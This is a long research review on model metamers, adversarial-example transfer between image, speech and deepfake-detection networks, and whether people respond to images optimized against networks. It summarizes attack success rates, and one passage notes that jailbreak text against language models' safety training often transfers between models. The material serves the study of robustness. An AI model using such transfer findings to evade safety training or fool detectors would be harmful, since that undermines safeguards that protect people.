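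Other networks generally failed to recognize late-stage metamers from a standard ResNet50 and did little better with those from self-supervised networks. They recognized metamers from adversarially trained networks more often. Across 219 stages of image networks and 144 stages of speech networks, the average rate at which other networks recognized a stage's metamers correlated strongly with the rate at which people did.

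Other networks tend to fail on the same metamers that people fail to recognize, so the invariances responsible are missing from both and belong mainly to the generating model. This correlation counts against the idea that all standard networks share the same invariances. If they all ignored an object's outline, for example, other networks would easily classify a metamer with a scrambled outline that people couldn't recognize. An average over 28 observer networks could still hide a few close relatives of the generating model that do recognize the images.

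Adversarial training seems to remove some of a network's private invariances, since other networks recognize the metamers of adversarially trained networks more easily than those of networks trained without it. If adversarial training had only replaced old quirks with new ones, other networks would have recognized the new metamers just as poorly.

Metamers from the standard speech network transferred better than those from the standard image network. Feather and colleagues suggest that this is because all their speech networks begin with the same fixed model of the inner ear. The networks all lose whatever that first stage discards, so they share at least those invariances.

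Networks that take graphs as input have a similar problem. On Cora, a standard dataset for such networks, Xu and colleagues found metamers whose features had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 to 0.15 with those of the original graph, though the networks gave about 95% of the nodes the same labels as in the original. They describe these invariances as partly shared and partly specific to an architecture. They did not test people.

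Metamers can fail on other networks even though adversarial perturbations often transfer, because the two searches start from different images. A perturbation starts from a photograph that already contains everything the observer normally uses, and it only has to change the observer's answer. A metamer starts from noise and gains only what the generating model responds to. If the observer also depends on something that the generating model ignores, that part of the image is still noise. Two networks can therefore share many features and still fail to recognize each other's metamers, so these failures are good evidence that the networks differ, but not that they have nothing in common.

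We would also expect such differences because these networks have far more adjustable weights than they need to fit their training data. Training therefore settles on one of many functions that fit the data equally well, and these functions can agree on photographs but differ on almost any other input.

### Brain predictions and robustness

Neuroscientists often judge a network by how well its activations predict brain recordings, but a high score on this test doesn't rule out these differences. When Feather and colleagues ran their experiment, three of the first five image networks ranked first, second and fourth on one such benchmark, yet people couldn't recognize the networks' late-stage metamers.

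Across 26 image networks, Feather and colleagues compared metamer recognition with how well each network predicted responses in four areas of the macaque visual system. None of the correlations was significant after correction for multiple tests. The networks' brain scores were all fairly similar, which left little variation for metamer recognition to correlate with. For speech networks, they used brain scans of eight people who had listened to 165 natural sounds. The correlation was −0.06 over the whole auditory cortex and 0.58 in a region that responds to speech, but even the higher correlation was not significant after correction. Natural inputs are a weak test of such differences, as in the two-number world.

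Accuracy on unusual pictures, such as line drawings and silhouettes, did not predict metamer recognition any better. On two common benchmarks of such pictures, the correlations were −0.16 and −0.17.

Across the 26 image networks, resistance to adversarial perturbations had a correlation of 0.73 with human recognition of final-stage metamers. Most of this came from the gap between two groups, since adversarially trained networks did better on both measures than the rest. In a separate set of 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation was 0.31 and not significant. With so few networks, this result is compatible with anything from no relationship to a fairly strong one.

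A comparison of two modified versions of AlexNet is more convincing. One of them, LowpassAlexNet, reduces aliasing, an error that occurs when a network shrinks its representation by dropping some of the values. For example, keeping every second value in a row of striped pixels, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, gives 1, 1, 1. A solid row of 1s gives the same result, so the stripes become a metamer of a plain white bar. If the network first averages each value with its neighbor, the stripes give 0.5 everywhere and match a gray bar. Fine stripes also look gray to a person at a distance, so this invariance is closer to a human one.

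The other version, VOneAlexNet, begins with fixed filters modeled on the first visual area of the primate brain, with noise added during training. The two versions were about equally robust to adversarial perturbations, and both were more robust than the original AlexNet. Yet people recognized LowpassAlexNet's metamers much more often than VOneAlexNet's. Other networks also recognized LowpassAlexNet's metamers from intermediate stages more often. At the final stages, reducing aliasing made little difference to how often people recognized the metamers, so the later part of the network has its own quirks.

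Robustness and metamer recognition don't always go together, because an adversarial perturbation changes the network's answer but not the person's, while a bad metamer changes the person's answer but not the network's. As an extreme example, if a network gives every image the same answer, no perturbation can change that answer, but every image is a metamer of every other.

### Metamers made for several networks at once

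If a metamer fails because the search exploited one network's quirks, matching several networks at once should help, as it did in the two-number world. Lukas, Mueller and colleagues tested this in *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025). Their search cycled through the networks, taking ten steps toward matching each one, for 40,000 steps in total. They drew the observers for each image from a pool of 31 networks, excluding those used to make it.

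Observers recognized an average of 42% of metamers made to match a late stage of four standard convolutional networks, compared with less than 20% in most earlier experiments. Results varied widely between observers, with a standard deviation of 24 percentage points. Lukas and colleagues also made metamers against 100 random sets of two to ten networks, mixing architectures and training methods. Other networks recognized 75% of these on average, but the metamers matched only a middle stage, where the task is easier.

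These results support the quirks reading of single-network metamers, since the images improve when the search can no longer rely on one network's quirks. They also limit that reading, because if the networks had nothing but quirks, a fifth network would recognize an image optimized against four others no better than it recognizes noise. The shared-features view from the previous section also predicted this improvement. Searching against several networks finds more of what they have in common than searching against one, which mostly finds that network's quirks.

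Metamers made against four standard transformers looked unnatural and transferred poorly to other networks. Lukas and colleagues then used four transformers trained to be more robust, three with adversarial training and one on corrupted images. The resulting metamers looked like clean reconstructions of the original photographs, even though the search had no prior to make them look natural. Other networks still recognized them poorly.

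Lukas and colleagues suggest that transformers process the whole image together and so preserve its general texture while losing small details that other networks need. This is plausible, but they did not test it. Only 8 of the 31 observer networks were transformers, so the robust transformer metamers were tested mostly on convolutional networks. The metamers' failure could also reflect quirks that many transformers share but convolutional networks lack.

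Lukas and colleagues measured recognition only in networks. When they call an image recognizable to humans, they rely on their own impression and on image-quality scores. They also cite the earlier finding that networks and people tend to recognize the same metamers. But that finding came from images optimized against one network at a time, and it may not hold for images optimized against several. A search that rewards agreement among networks could find patterns that most networks use but people do not see, such as the non-robust features described in the previous section. An experiment with human participants could settle this, and the images for it already exist.

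### What the metamer test can miss

Feather and colleagues point out that a network could pass their test without recognizing anything. If it copied its input from stage to stage, its only metamer of a dog photograph would be that photograph, which people would recognize. This partly explains the good results for early stages, whose metamers closely resemble the originals. A pass is more informative when the metamer looks different from the original and people still classify it correctly, as happened at late stages of some of the better networks.

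People may fail to recognize an optimized input even if their brains compute what the network computes. For instance, people use averages over time when they listen to sound textures, but they can't recognize a spoken word from a sound that matches it only in those averages. This shows only that the averages are not enough to recognize speech.

Another difficulty is that a reference image has a huge number of metamers, and the search may not sample them evenly. Uneven sampling can't explain the basic result, since even one unrecognizable metamer reveals an invariance that people lack. But it could distort comparisons between networks. If the search finds one network's quirks more easily than another's, the first network will look less human than it should.

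The invariance search of Tausani and colleagues gives a different picture. It can push an image away from the original at any chosen stage of the network, not only in its pixels. For a standard ResNet50, people recognized the results better when the search pushed at a late stage than when it pushed at the pixels. The reverse was true for a network adversarially trained against perturbations of limited straight-line distance. The adversarially trained network's images were easier to recognize at every stage, but the difference shrank at later stages. The search also used an image generator, which kept the images close to natural ones, so the two experiments differ in more than which metamers they sample. How inhuman a network looks depends on the search, though the order of the two networks did not change here.

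Another possibility is that human recognition doesn't rely on invariance in the same way. The brain might keep a word's identity and the speaker's voice in separate parts of one representation. A listener could then recognize the word in any voice while still representing the voices as different. Feather and colleagues suggest that training on several tasks might push networks toward such an arrangement, since training only to name words doesn't require a network to preserve the voice.

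One objection is that people may have quirks too. Another referee of the 2019 paper imagined optimizing an input to reproduce one person's brain activity, and doubted that anyone else would recognize the result. If they didn't, invariances that no other system shares would be normal in any system that recognizes things, and people's failure to recognize network metamers would be weak evidence about how humanlike the networks are. Nobody can run this experiment, because it requires far more detailed measurements of brain responses than current methods provide.

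Feather and colleagues reply that adversarial training and reduced aliasing both removed many of the private invariances in their networks. A recognition system can therefore work without them, and further changes might remove more. This reasonably answers the claim that such quirks are unavoidable, but it doesn't show that people lack them, and even the best networks had late-stage metamers that were harder to recognize than natural inputs. The objection also doesn't affect the comparison between networks, because that evidence doesn't depend on what people's private invariances are like.

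Researchers can look for human metamers through behavior instead. Raina, Leite and colleagues (2026), in *Generating metamers of human scene understanding*, tracked the eye movements of 45 people viewing photographs. An image generator then produced a new version of each scene from sharp detail where the person had looked and a blurred view of the rest. Five seconds after the original disappeared, the person saw either the original or the new version for 200 milliseconds and judged whether it was the same scene. If the person judged the new version to be the same, it counted as a metamer. These metamers show what a person retains from a brief look, and they can differ between viewers. But the generator produces only realistic scenes, so this method could not find a private human invariance whose images look like noise to everyone else.

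## The case that transfer shows shared behaviour and training, not shared representations

An optimized input is fed into a network and affects its output, so two networks can respond to it in exactly the same way even if their intermediate activations look nothing alike. Gupta and colleagues based the shared-behavior interpretation of transfer on this point in October 2025.

### Same answers from different activations

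Their derivation starts from a network whose response is a weighted sum of its activations, f(x) = w·φ(x). The weights w are called the readout. To build a second network, they multiply the activations by the inverse of a matrix Q and change the readout to compensate:

$$\tilde\varphi(x) = Q^{-1}\varphi(x), \qquad \tilde w = Q^{T} w$$

Suppose we copy a network, then multiply the copy's features φ(x) by Q⁻¹ and its readout weights w by Q, where Q is any invertible matrix. The two changes cancel, since w·QQ⁻¹φ(x) = w·φ(x), so both networks give the same response to every input. Any adversarial perturbation made for one network therefore has its full effect on the other. Exact metamers also transfer, because two inputs with equal activations in the first network also have equal activations in the second.

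Now suppose someone adds the same vector δ directly to both networks' activations without changing the input. The first network's response changes by w·δ and the second's by w·Qδ. These changes are equal for every δ only if Q leaves w unchanged, in which case both networks have the same readout.

The toy network that stored −x₁ is the case Q = −1, where the effect reverses. When Q is a quarter turn, the effect can vanish. Suppose the first network stores two numbers (a, b) and reads off a. The second stores (−b, a) and also reads off a, its second number. Adding 1 to the first stored number in each network raises the first network's response by 1 and leaves the second's unchanged.

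Most rotations in a high-dimensional space are nearly as bad. A δ of fixed length has the largest effect on the first network when it points along w. The fraction of that effect that carries over to the second network is the transfer ratio, which equals the cosine of the angle between w and Qw. For a random rotation in H dimensions the ratio averages zero, and its expected size is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi H}}$$

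With H = 512, this comes to 0.035, so a perturbation that raises the first network's response by 1 typically changes the second's by about 0.035, and half the time the change is a decrease. By Gupta and colleagues' bound, fewer than 1 in 10,000 random rotations would give a ratio of at least 0.2 in either direction.

### Ten classifiers that differ only in random seed

To test this on real networks, Gupta and colleagues trained ten ResNet18 classifiers on CIFAR-10 to about 95% accuracy, differing only in random seed. They took 20 images of one class and searched for a single perturbation that would get all 20 classified as one chosen wrong class. They applied the perturbation either to the pixels or to the activations at layer 1, 5, 7 or 9, which the rest of the network then processed as usual.

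The pixel perturbations worked about as well, or slightly less well, on networks not used to find them. The activation perturbations succeeded on the models used to find them, but much less often on new networks. Layer 1 was a partial exception, perhaps because the networks' activations have not diverged much that early. Optimizing against seven networks at once seemed to help no more than optimizing against one. The rotation picture predicts this for activations, since a perturbation tuned to seven sets of coordinates would not be expected to suit an eighth.

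The pixel result may be weaker than it looks, because the limits may have been loose enough for the search to draw a picture of the target class. They ran from 0.25 to 1.0 per number. If pixel values ran from 0 to 1, as they commonly do, even the smallest limit was a quarter of the full range.

The activation result also has a simpler explanation than rotation. Training doesn't fix the order of a network's units, so two networks could learn the same 512 features in different orders. Changing unit 5 would then affect a different feature in each network. Separately trained networks will therefore nearly always fail this test, even if they have learned the same features.

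The same team found that in language models and in models that take both text and images, text designed to get past safety training often transferred, while attacks on internal activations transferred only between models with closely aligned activations. Thirteen versions of one Llama model, most of them fine-tuned on different data, had average cosine similarities above 0.9, compared with below 0.05 for independently developed models. Yet some of the independent pairs scored as high as 0.99 on CKA, a similarity score that ignores rotation.

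### Which differences count

Whether two networks related by a rotation share a representation depends on the purpose of the comparison. Distances between inputs are the same in both, and any weighted sum of one network's activations can also be written as a weighted sum of the other's. Even the failed perturbation works after translation, because adding Q⁻¹δ to the second network's activations has the same effect as adding δ to the first's. The networks should count as the same for someone asking whether both encode "cat", but as different for someone who wants to copy measurements or edits between them.

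The failures that Gupta and colleagues report are therefore good evidence that separately trained networks use different coordinates, but only weakly suggest that they encode different things. A follow-up experiment could estimate Q from natural inputs, use it to translate the activation perturbation, and test whether the translated perturbation transfers. The derivation is also consistent with the shared-features view, because Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as a function of the image, and the two networks compute the same functions.

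Networks can differ by more than a change of coordinates, though. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out every optimal solution for networks with one hidden layer that compute only weighted sums. Most of these solutions put almost no constraint on the hidden activations. In a task that placed items in a hierarchy, they picked an optimal solution in which the items' hidden activations formed the shape of an elephant when plotted. A hidden layer can also carry information that the task doesn't need and the readout cancels. Two networks that compute the same function may therefore differ even in the information that can be read linearly from their hidden layers.

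Additional constraints remove much of this freedom. Among optimal solutions with the smallest weights, the training data completely determine how similar any two inputs' hidden activations are, so the solutions' activations can differ only by a rotation or reflection. Braun and colleagues also show that robustness to noise in the weights requires representations that reflect the task, whereas robustness to noisy inputs does not. Their simulations suggest that these principles also hold in nonlinear networks. So if separately trained networks have similar activations, their similar behavior can't fully explain why.

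A classifier's probabilities over many labels reveal more about its activations than a single response does. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) starts from a known result about models that compare a final activation vector with one vector per label. If two such models give exactly the same probabilities for every input, their final representations differ only by an invertible linear map, provided the vectors span the whole space. This result seems to let us infer similar representations from matching behaviour.

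The guarantee that two networks' representations are linearly related fails when their output probabilities match only almost exactly. Suppose two networks both call a photograph a dog with probability 0.999. The first gives 0.0009 to cat and 0.0001 to truck, and the second does the reverse. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are, is only about 0.002. But the first network places this dog nearer to cats, and the second places it nearer to trucks. Nielsen and colleagues prove that the divergence can be arbitrarily small even when no linear map comes close to relating the two representations. They found a similar mismatch between some CIFAR-10 classifiers that performed about equally well.

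### Any wrong answer, or the same wrong answer

If networks agree on which images show dogs but disagree on which other images are close to being dogs, a perturbation meant to cause any wrong answer should transfer more easily than one meant to cause a particular wrong answer. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) found this pattern in five ImageNet classifiers in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*. Images optimized to cause any wrong answer fooled the other networks between 61% and 95% of the time. When images were optimized for a chosen label, the other networks gave that label at most 4% of the time.

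Optimizing images against four networks together raised the rate at which the fifth gave the intended wrong label to between 11% and 46%, but it required larger changes to the images. The networks' gradients were almost at right angles to each other, so the direction that changed one network's output fastest had little effect on another's. Yet in the slice of image space that Liu and colleagues plotted, the networks' boundaries around the correct class lay close together. The distance an image could move before losing its correct label was roughly similar across the networks, but the label that replaced it varied much more.

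Better searches have since narrowed the gap. Wang and colleagues' February 2026 benchmark includes several methods in both versions, again starting from ResNet-50. The three in this table vary the transformations they use during the search, either randomly or deliberately.

| Search method | VGG-16, any wrong answer | VGG-16, chosen answer | ViT, any wrong answer | ViT, chosen answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
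| OPS | 98.8% | 19.7% | 90.6% | 13.0% |
| BSR | 96.8% | 27.2% | 54.3% | 4.4% |
| L2T | 95.1% | 80.5% | 63.2% | 41.5% |

Of the three attacks, OPS is the best at making an unseen network misclassify images but the worst at making VGG-16 predict the intended class. An untargeted success rate of 99% is therefore weak evidence that two networks respond to the same class-specific patterns. The L2T result is much stronger evidence, because VGG-16 would almost never pick the intended class out of a thousand by chance. It must respond to much of what the search found in ResNet-50. The result also means that the near-zero rates of 2016 were partly due to weak searches.

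The choice of attack and model weights can still make transfer results misleading. Wang and colleagues found that several newer attacks transferred less well than older attacks missing from the original comparisons. They also warn that recent ResNet weights are more robust than older ones, so two experiments on "ResNet-50" may not have used equally vulnerable networks.

### What shared data can do alone

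Shared training data can produce transfer even when no model is used to generate the inputs. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) averaged the images of handwritten 3s, averaged the 7s, and shifted each image along the difference between the two averages. Accuracy fell from 98.2% to 39% for a linear classifier, from 99.3% to 43% for a fully connected network, and from 99.9% to 76% for a convolutional network. People could still read the digits, though some had a faint trace of the other digit over them.

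The classifiers failed because they had all learned to follow a difference in the data. The shift was found without searching through a network, so it could not exploit quirks of a generating model. Tramèr and colleagues argue that any accurate linear or quadratic classifier on this task will be vulnerable to the same shift.

They also counted how many independent directions of attack two networks share. For a typical digit, they found about 44 mutually perpendicular perturbations that fooled one fully connected network, and about 25 of these also fooled a second. For two convolutional networks, the numbers were 15 and 2. Even a small overlap can matter, since random mixtures of the first convolutional network's perturbations fooled the second 63% of the time.

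Adversarial examples transfer partly because the perturbations go well past the decision boundary. In the direction of an adversarial perturbation, the average distance from a digit to a fully connected network's boundary was 1.64, and the boundaries of two such networks were only 0.32 apart. The perturbations had a length of 5. Perturbations that long can transfer even if the two networks' boundaries are only roughly in the same place.

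But shared data does not guarantee transfer. Tramèr and colleagues added a two-pixel code to images of 3s and 7s, giving the two pixels the same sign in every 7 and opposite signs in every 3. A quadratic classifier can use this code to predict the label perfectly, but a linear one cannot use it. Before the change, perturbations transferred between the two classifiers more than 60% of the time. Afterward, both were still easy to fool, but neither one's perturbations worked on the other. Shared data produces transfer when networks learn the same patterns from it, and this explanation is hard to distinguish from the shared-features view.

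### Shared architecture and shared pretraining

Networks also resemble each other because people build them from the same parts. Mamede, Neto and Sequeira separated the effects of several of these parts in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (September 2026). They trained 60 detectors of manipulated faces, one for every combination of six architectures, two kinds of pretraining and five training sets. Pretraining is an earlier round of training on another task, here either ImageNet classification or face recognition. They then perturbed 2,000 fake images against each detector so that it would classify them as real, and tested the perturbed images on the other 59.

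Two detectors with the same architecture may also share training data, so simple averages would mix the effects of the two. Mamede and colleagues therefore compared pairs that matched in the other respects. The table gives the increase in success rate, in percentage points, when a pair of detectors shares one property. AutoAttack is a standard set of searches for perturbations, and CW–EOT searches for perturbations that still work after the image is slightly rotated, shifted or blurred with noise.

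| Shared property | AutoAttack | CW–EOT |
|---|---|---|
| Exact architecture | 22.34 | 13.48 |
| Pretraining | 9.39 | 21.25 |
| Training data | 3.19 | 19.03 |
| Broad family (convolutional or transformer) | 3.73 | 7.12 |

All eight increases were statistically significant. Under CW–EOT, pretraining mattered most, even though every detector had since trained on a different task, so fine-tuning evidently does not erase the sensitivities a network starts with. Mamede and colleagues suggest that AutoAttack depends more on the local shape of a network's responses, which a common architecture would make similar, while CW–EOT depends more on cues learned from data. They did not measure gradients or representations, so this is a guess. They also trained each configuration only once, so it is unclear how much the results would vary with the random seed.

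Other evidence on architecture is mixed. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) reports strong transfer between smaller and larger versions of DenseNet, EfficientNet and ViT after ordinary training. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, however, perturbations made for one ResNet did not reliably transfer to other ResNets better than perturbations made for a different kind of network did. Training can matter more than architecture. Li and colleagues found that perturbations transferred more easily between architectures than between training methods. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) likewise reports almost no similarity in adversarial sensitivity between standard classifiers of different designs, but consistent similarity among adversarially trained ones.

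### Telling these causes from convergence

Convergence means that separately trained systems come to represent inputs in similar ways. Transfer counts as evidence of convergence only if the experiment rules out the more ordinary causes, each of which requires a different control.

Using models trained on different data rules out patterns that happen to occur in one set of examples. Szegedy and colleagues used separate halves of one collection, but both halves share whatever the whole collection has in common, such as the cameras or the way people chose the pictures, so separate collections are better. Using different architectures rules out similarities that come from the design. Pretraining also needs to differ, which is easy to forget because two models with different names and different final training data may have started from the same weights. A targeted effect, with many possible target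 classes, rules out the possibility that the perturbation simply damages any network that receives it.

The strictest test in the deepfake experiment still left common causes that could explain transfer. Mamede and colleagues excluded every source detector that had the target's architecture or had seen its complete set of manipulated training images, but they allowed source and target to share their pretraining. At least one perturbation from the remaining detectors fooled the target on 64.48% of images, averaged over targets. However, each image had at least 60 chances to succeed, from 30 or more source detectors and two attacks. A single attack from a single detector succeeded on average only 7% or 20% of the time, depending on the method. And because the only possible answers were "real" and "fake", every wrong answer was the targeted one.

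Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer*, combined two of the stronger controls by using source and target models that shared no labels and were trained on separate datasets. To push the target model toward a class the source model had never been trained on, they aimed at a related class that the source model had been trained on. This produced targeted transfer, which is hard to attribute to shared labelled examples.

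An earlier test went further in one respect, by using a commercial service, Clarifai, whose training data, architecture and labels the attackers did not know. Liu and colleagues sent it 100 targeted images made for VGG-16 and 100 made for four networks together. They judged Clarifai's labels to be close to the target for 2% of the first group and 18% of the second. For one image aimed at "stupa", a Buddhist monument, Clarifai returned "Buddha" and "temple". Its model may still have been trained on ImageNet or started from weights trained on it, and nobody outside the company could check.

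## Whether people respond to images optimized for standard networks

People are about as independent an observer as a transfer test can have, because human vision differs from every image classifier in its architecture, what it learned from and how it learned. If an image optimized against networks has its intended effect on people, shared design or shared pretraining can't be the cause. The effect is unlikely to be large, because people still see a dog in a slightly perturbed photograph of one. Experimenters have therefore looked for small effects, and much of their disagreement is about how to measure them.

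### Photographs shown for 63 milliseconds

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, searched for perturbations that would fool ten convolutional networks at once. They placed a simulated retina in front of each network to blur images more toward the edges, as the eye does. Each pixel could change by up to 32 of 255 brightness levels. People could notice a change of that size, but given enough time they generally still saw the original object.

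Thirty-eight participants saw each photograph for about 63 milliseconds, followed by a burst of noise patterns. They then chose between two classes: cat or dog, spider or snake, broccoli or cabbage. As a control, some photographs carried the perturbation upside down, which adds as much noise but no longer lines up with the picture. On two networks that were not used to optimize the perturbations, the upright versions worked 57% to 89% of the time, while the flipped ones changed fewer than 1.5% of answers.

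People also made more mistakes with the upright perturbations. All seven of the earlier researchers, with new coauthors, reported the data again in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023), with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 9 percentage points for the difference.

The perturbation might have caused these errors by hiding the dog's face rather than by adding anything catlike. When Veerabadran and colleagues ran the cat-and-dog task with no time limit, participants got 13.5% of the upright images wrong, compared with 8.9% of the controls. The researchers accept that hidden detail may explain some of the original effect. Given the 4.6-point gap, hidden detail could explain a good part of it.

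In another condition from 2018, Elsayed and colleagues took photographs of something else, such as an airplane, and perturbed them toward one of two classes, such as cat or dog. Participants had to choose between those two classes, so there was no correct answer for the perturbation to hide. They chose the target class more than half the time for all three pairs of classes. The bias was significant among their faster answers but not among the slowest third. The limit on the perturbations was even looser here, at 40 brightness levels, so people may have been responding to visible traces of the target class.

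### Guessing the network's label

In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) showed people images that other researchers had made only to fool networks. They used neither the simulated retina nor the time limit. The main set was 48 fooling images, patterns that an evolutionary search had altered until AlexNet confidently gave each one a label such as "bagel" or "pinwheel". Their creators had described such images as "totally unrecognizable to human eyes".

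Participants heard that a machine had labelled the pictures, and they tried to guess its answers. In one version they were simply asked "What is this?" The table shows how many of them beat chance and how often they agreed with the network on average. Most of the averages come from a reanalysis by Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* The last column corrects for guessing with

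$$g = \frac{p-c}{1-c}$$

where p is the average agreement and c is the agreement expected from chance. If people either knew the network's answer or guessed evenly among the options, g would be the share of trials on which they knew it.

| Task | Participants above chance | Average agreement | Chance | Corrected (g) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fooling image: network's label or a random one | 98% | 74.2% | 50% | 48% |
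| Fooling image: network's first or second choice | 91% | 61.6% | 50% | 23% |
| Fooling image: guess the network's label from 48 | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% | 8% |
| Fooling image: "What is this?", 48 labels | 90% | 10.0% | 2.1% | 8% |
| Label: find the matching image among eight that look like static | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% | 19% |
| Altered digit: nine possible wrong answers | 89% | 16.0% | 11.1% | 5% |
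| Photograph with a small noisy patch: two labels | 87% | 73.5% | 50% | 47% |
| 3D object with an altered surface: two labels | 83% | 59.6% | 50% | 19% |

The first column hardly changes from task to task, while the last column varies almost tenfold. The high figure for noisy patches may not mean much, because some of the patches look like small pictures of the target class.

### Ninety percent of people, ten percent of answers

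In the two tasks with 48 labels, about 90% of participants were above chance, but the average participant matched AlexNet on only about 5 of the 48 images. Random guessing gives one match on average, so Zhou and Firestone counted everyone with two or more matches as above chance, plus half of those with exactly one. Dujmović and colleagues calculate that 45% of participants guessing at random would count as above chance under this rule.

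The count also rises quickly as agreement improves. If every participant had a one-in-ten chance of matching the network on each image, about 98% of them would count as above chance. Showing more images would raise the count further, even if nobody got better at the task. None of the 335 participants in the two tasks matched AlexNet on 24 or more of the 48 images.

Firestone refereed Dujmović and colleagues' paper, and eLife published his comments with it. He defends the count by comparing it to a diet trial. If 95% of dieters lose some weight, the diet isn't totally ineffective, even if we don't know how much they lost. He had set out to refute the claim that the images were totally unrecognizable, and the count does refute it. But we can learn little from it about how closely people's judgments resemble a network's. For that we need the average agreement, which is low in the 48-label tasks.

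The average combines images with very different levels of agreement. Dujmović and colleagues found that agreement on 21 of the 48 images was no better than chance. A few others, such as one labelled "chainlink fence", looked like the object named. When people chose from all 48 labels, the network's label was on average the ninth or tenth most popular choice.

### Labels that fit equally well

If people see a volcano in an image that a network labels "volcano", the other labels on offer should have little effect on whether they choose that one. Dujmović and colleagues tested this with ten of the fooling images and four labels per image. One image was a fluorescent orange curve that the network labeled "volcano". In the harder condition, the other labels were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", which can also involve a glowing curve.

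People agreed with the network 28.5% of the time when the alternatives were these competing labels and 49.8% of the time when they were random labels. Guessing would give 25%. Corrected for guessing, the rates were 5% and 33% for the same ten images. People were evidently using color and shape to rule out labels that didn't fit, then guessing among the rest. The network put more than 99% of its probability on "volcano" even though it could also choose any of the competing labels.

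Firestone objects in a review that the experimenters are people too, so they could pick whichever competing labels would look best to other people. The objection is fair, because a hand-picked competitor can show that people don't find the network's label the best description, but not that the label is unrelated to the image. Zhou and Firestone had already tried a less subjective competitor, the network's own second choice, and people still preferred the network's first choice 61.6% of the time. Dujmović and colleagues reply that the second choice may be an easy competitor, because the network gave it almost no probability.

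The choice of images mattered as much as the choice of labels. The evolutionary search produced five images for each class, and Dujmović and colleagues asked 100 people which of the five looked most and least like the class. Other participants then did the labelling task with randomly chosen alternative labels. Their agreement with the network was well above chance for the images that looked most like their class and below chance for those that looked least like it, although the network was equally confident about both. If people and the network shared a concept of "penguin", people should have chosen that label more often than chance for any image that the network confidently called a penguin.

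In another experiment, Dujmović and colleagues used gradients to alter random noise until AlexNet or ResNet-18 was more than 99% confident of a class. Participants saw three such images beside real photographs of the class and picked the best match. They performed at chance overall and did not do significantly better on any single image. Firestone accepts this result but suggests that the eye may be unable to resolve the patterns, in which case the failure would be weak evidence about how people recognize objects.

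After referees also asked how well networks would do on images made for other networks, Dujmović and colleagues added an experiment with 20 evolved images that at least nine of ten ImageNet networks had confidently given the same label. Any two networks agreed on more than 90% of these images. People chose the networks' label more often than chance when the alternative labels were random, but slightly less often than chance when the alternatives were competitive.

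The design made a low score likely, because the competing labels came from what 20 other people said the images looked like, and one of the researchers had already removed any image that resembled its label. Even so, the experiment shows that ten networks can agree almost unanimously on a label for an image when people would choose a different one.

### Nearly identical pairs with no time limit

In their later experiments, Veerabadran and colleagues optimized perturbations of only 2 to 16 brightness levels against six networks and let people look at the images for as long as they liked. Participants saw two altered versions of the same photograph side by side and picked the one that looked more like a cat, for example. Both versions showed the same object, so the object could not determine the choice. About 390 people took part in each experiment.

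| Original photograph | Versions compared | Choices above 50% (95% interval) | Other possible explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cat | Perturbed to be more catlike or less catlike | 3 to 5 points | One version is sharper |
| Not a cat | Perturbed toward cat, or with the same perturbation mirrored | 5 to 7 points | One version looks more distorted |
| Neither a cat nor a truck | Perturbed toward cat or toward truck | 5 to 7 points | People interpret the odd question differently |

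The comparison of cat and truck perturbations is the most informative. Participants saw the same pairs of images under both questions, and were sometimes asked which image was more catlike and sometimes which was more trucklike. Someone who always picked the sharper or more distorted image would agree with the networks on one question and disagree on the other, and so score 50% overall. To score above 50%, participants must respond to something specific to the class.

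People may not be responding to very specific features, though. Each pair of classes in this experiment contained an animal and a manufactured object: sheep and chair, dog and bottle, cat and truck, and elephant and clock. If people associate soft, irregular texture with animals and straight edges with objects, and the perturbations contain a little of each, people would score above 50% on all four pairs without responding to anything particular to cats or clocks. The 2018 experiment used closer pairs, such as cat and dog, but with much larger perturbations.

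The effect on people is also much smaller than the effect on networks. When pixels could change by at most 2 brightness levels, people chose the version that the networks predicted 52% of the time, while a network not used to optimize the images chose it 85.3% of the time. After correcting for guessing, the rates are 4% for people and 71% for the network. In *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too*, Elsayed and Mozer (2024) say that participants typically felt they were choosing arbitrarily.

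Such a weak bias is detectable only because the experiments were large. Each participant made 96 scored choices, so a bias of 6 percentage points means agreeing with the networks about 54 times instead of 48. One person's score can vary that much by luck, but the 389 participants made about 37,000 choices in total, so luck largely averages out.

Veerabadran and colleagues also checked whether the images that most affected people were the ones that most affected a network left out of the search. The correlations were weak, from 0.13 to 0.29. But each image pair received only about two dozen judgments on average, so chance variation would have kept the correlations low even if people and the network were sensitive to much the same things.

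These results suggest that people are somewhat sensitive to the same statistical patterns in photographs that networks rely on, but they don't show that people and networks use the same categories. Participants made few errors when naming the object in a single perturbed image, even at the highest limit of 16. People still see an omelet perturbed toward "cat" as an omelet, while a network classifies it as a cat. By the definition in the first section, people and networks therefore have different boundaries for the category "cat".

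The bias complicates the shared-features interpretation, in which networks use predictive patterns that people cannot see. People may detect some of these patterns faintly and give them almost no weight. Or they may respond only to the robust features that ordinary perturbations also contain. Goh found small amounts of these features in the relabelling experiment. The comparison of architectures somewhat supports this second explanation.

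### Edges and the choice of architecture

Veerabadran and colleagues made one set of perturbations with convolutional networks and another with self-attention networks, which compare all parts of an image with each other, as transformers do. Both kinds of network had the same training data and classified about 86% of ImageNet photographs correctly. In separate tests, people chose the predicted image 51.5% of the time when the perturbations came from convolutional networks and 52.5% when they came from self-attention networks. The difference was not quite statistically significant.

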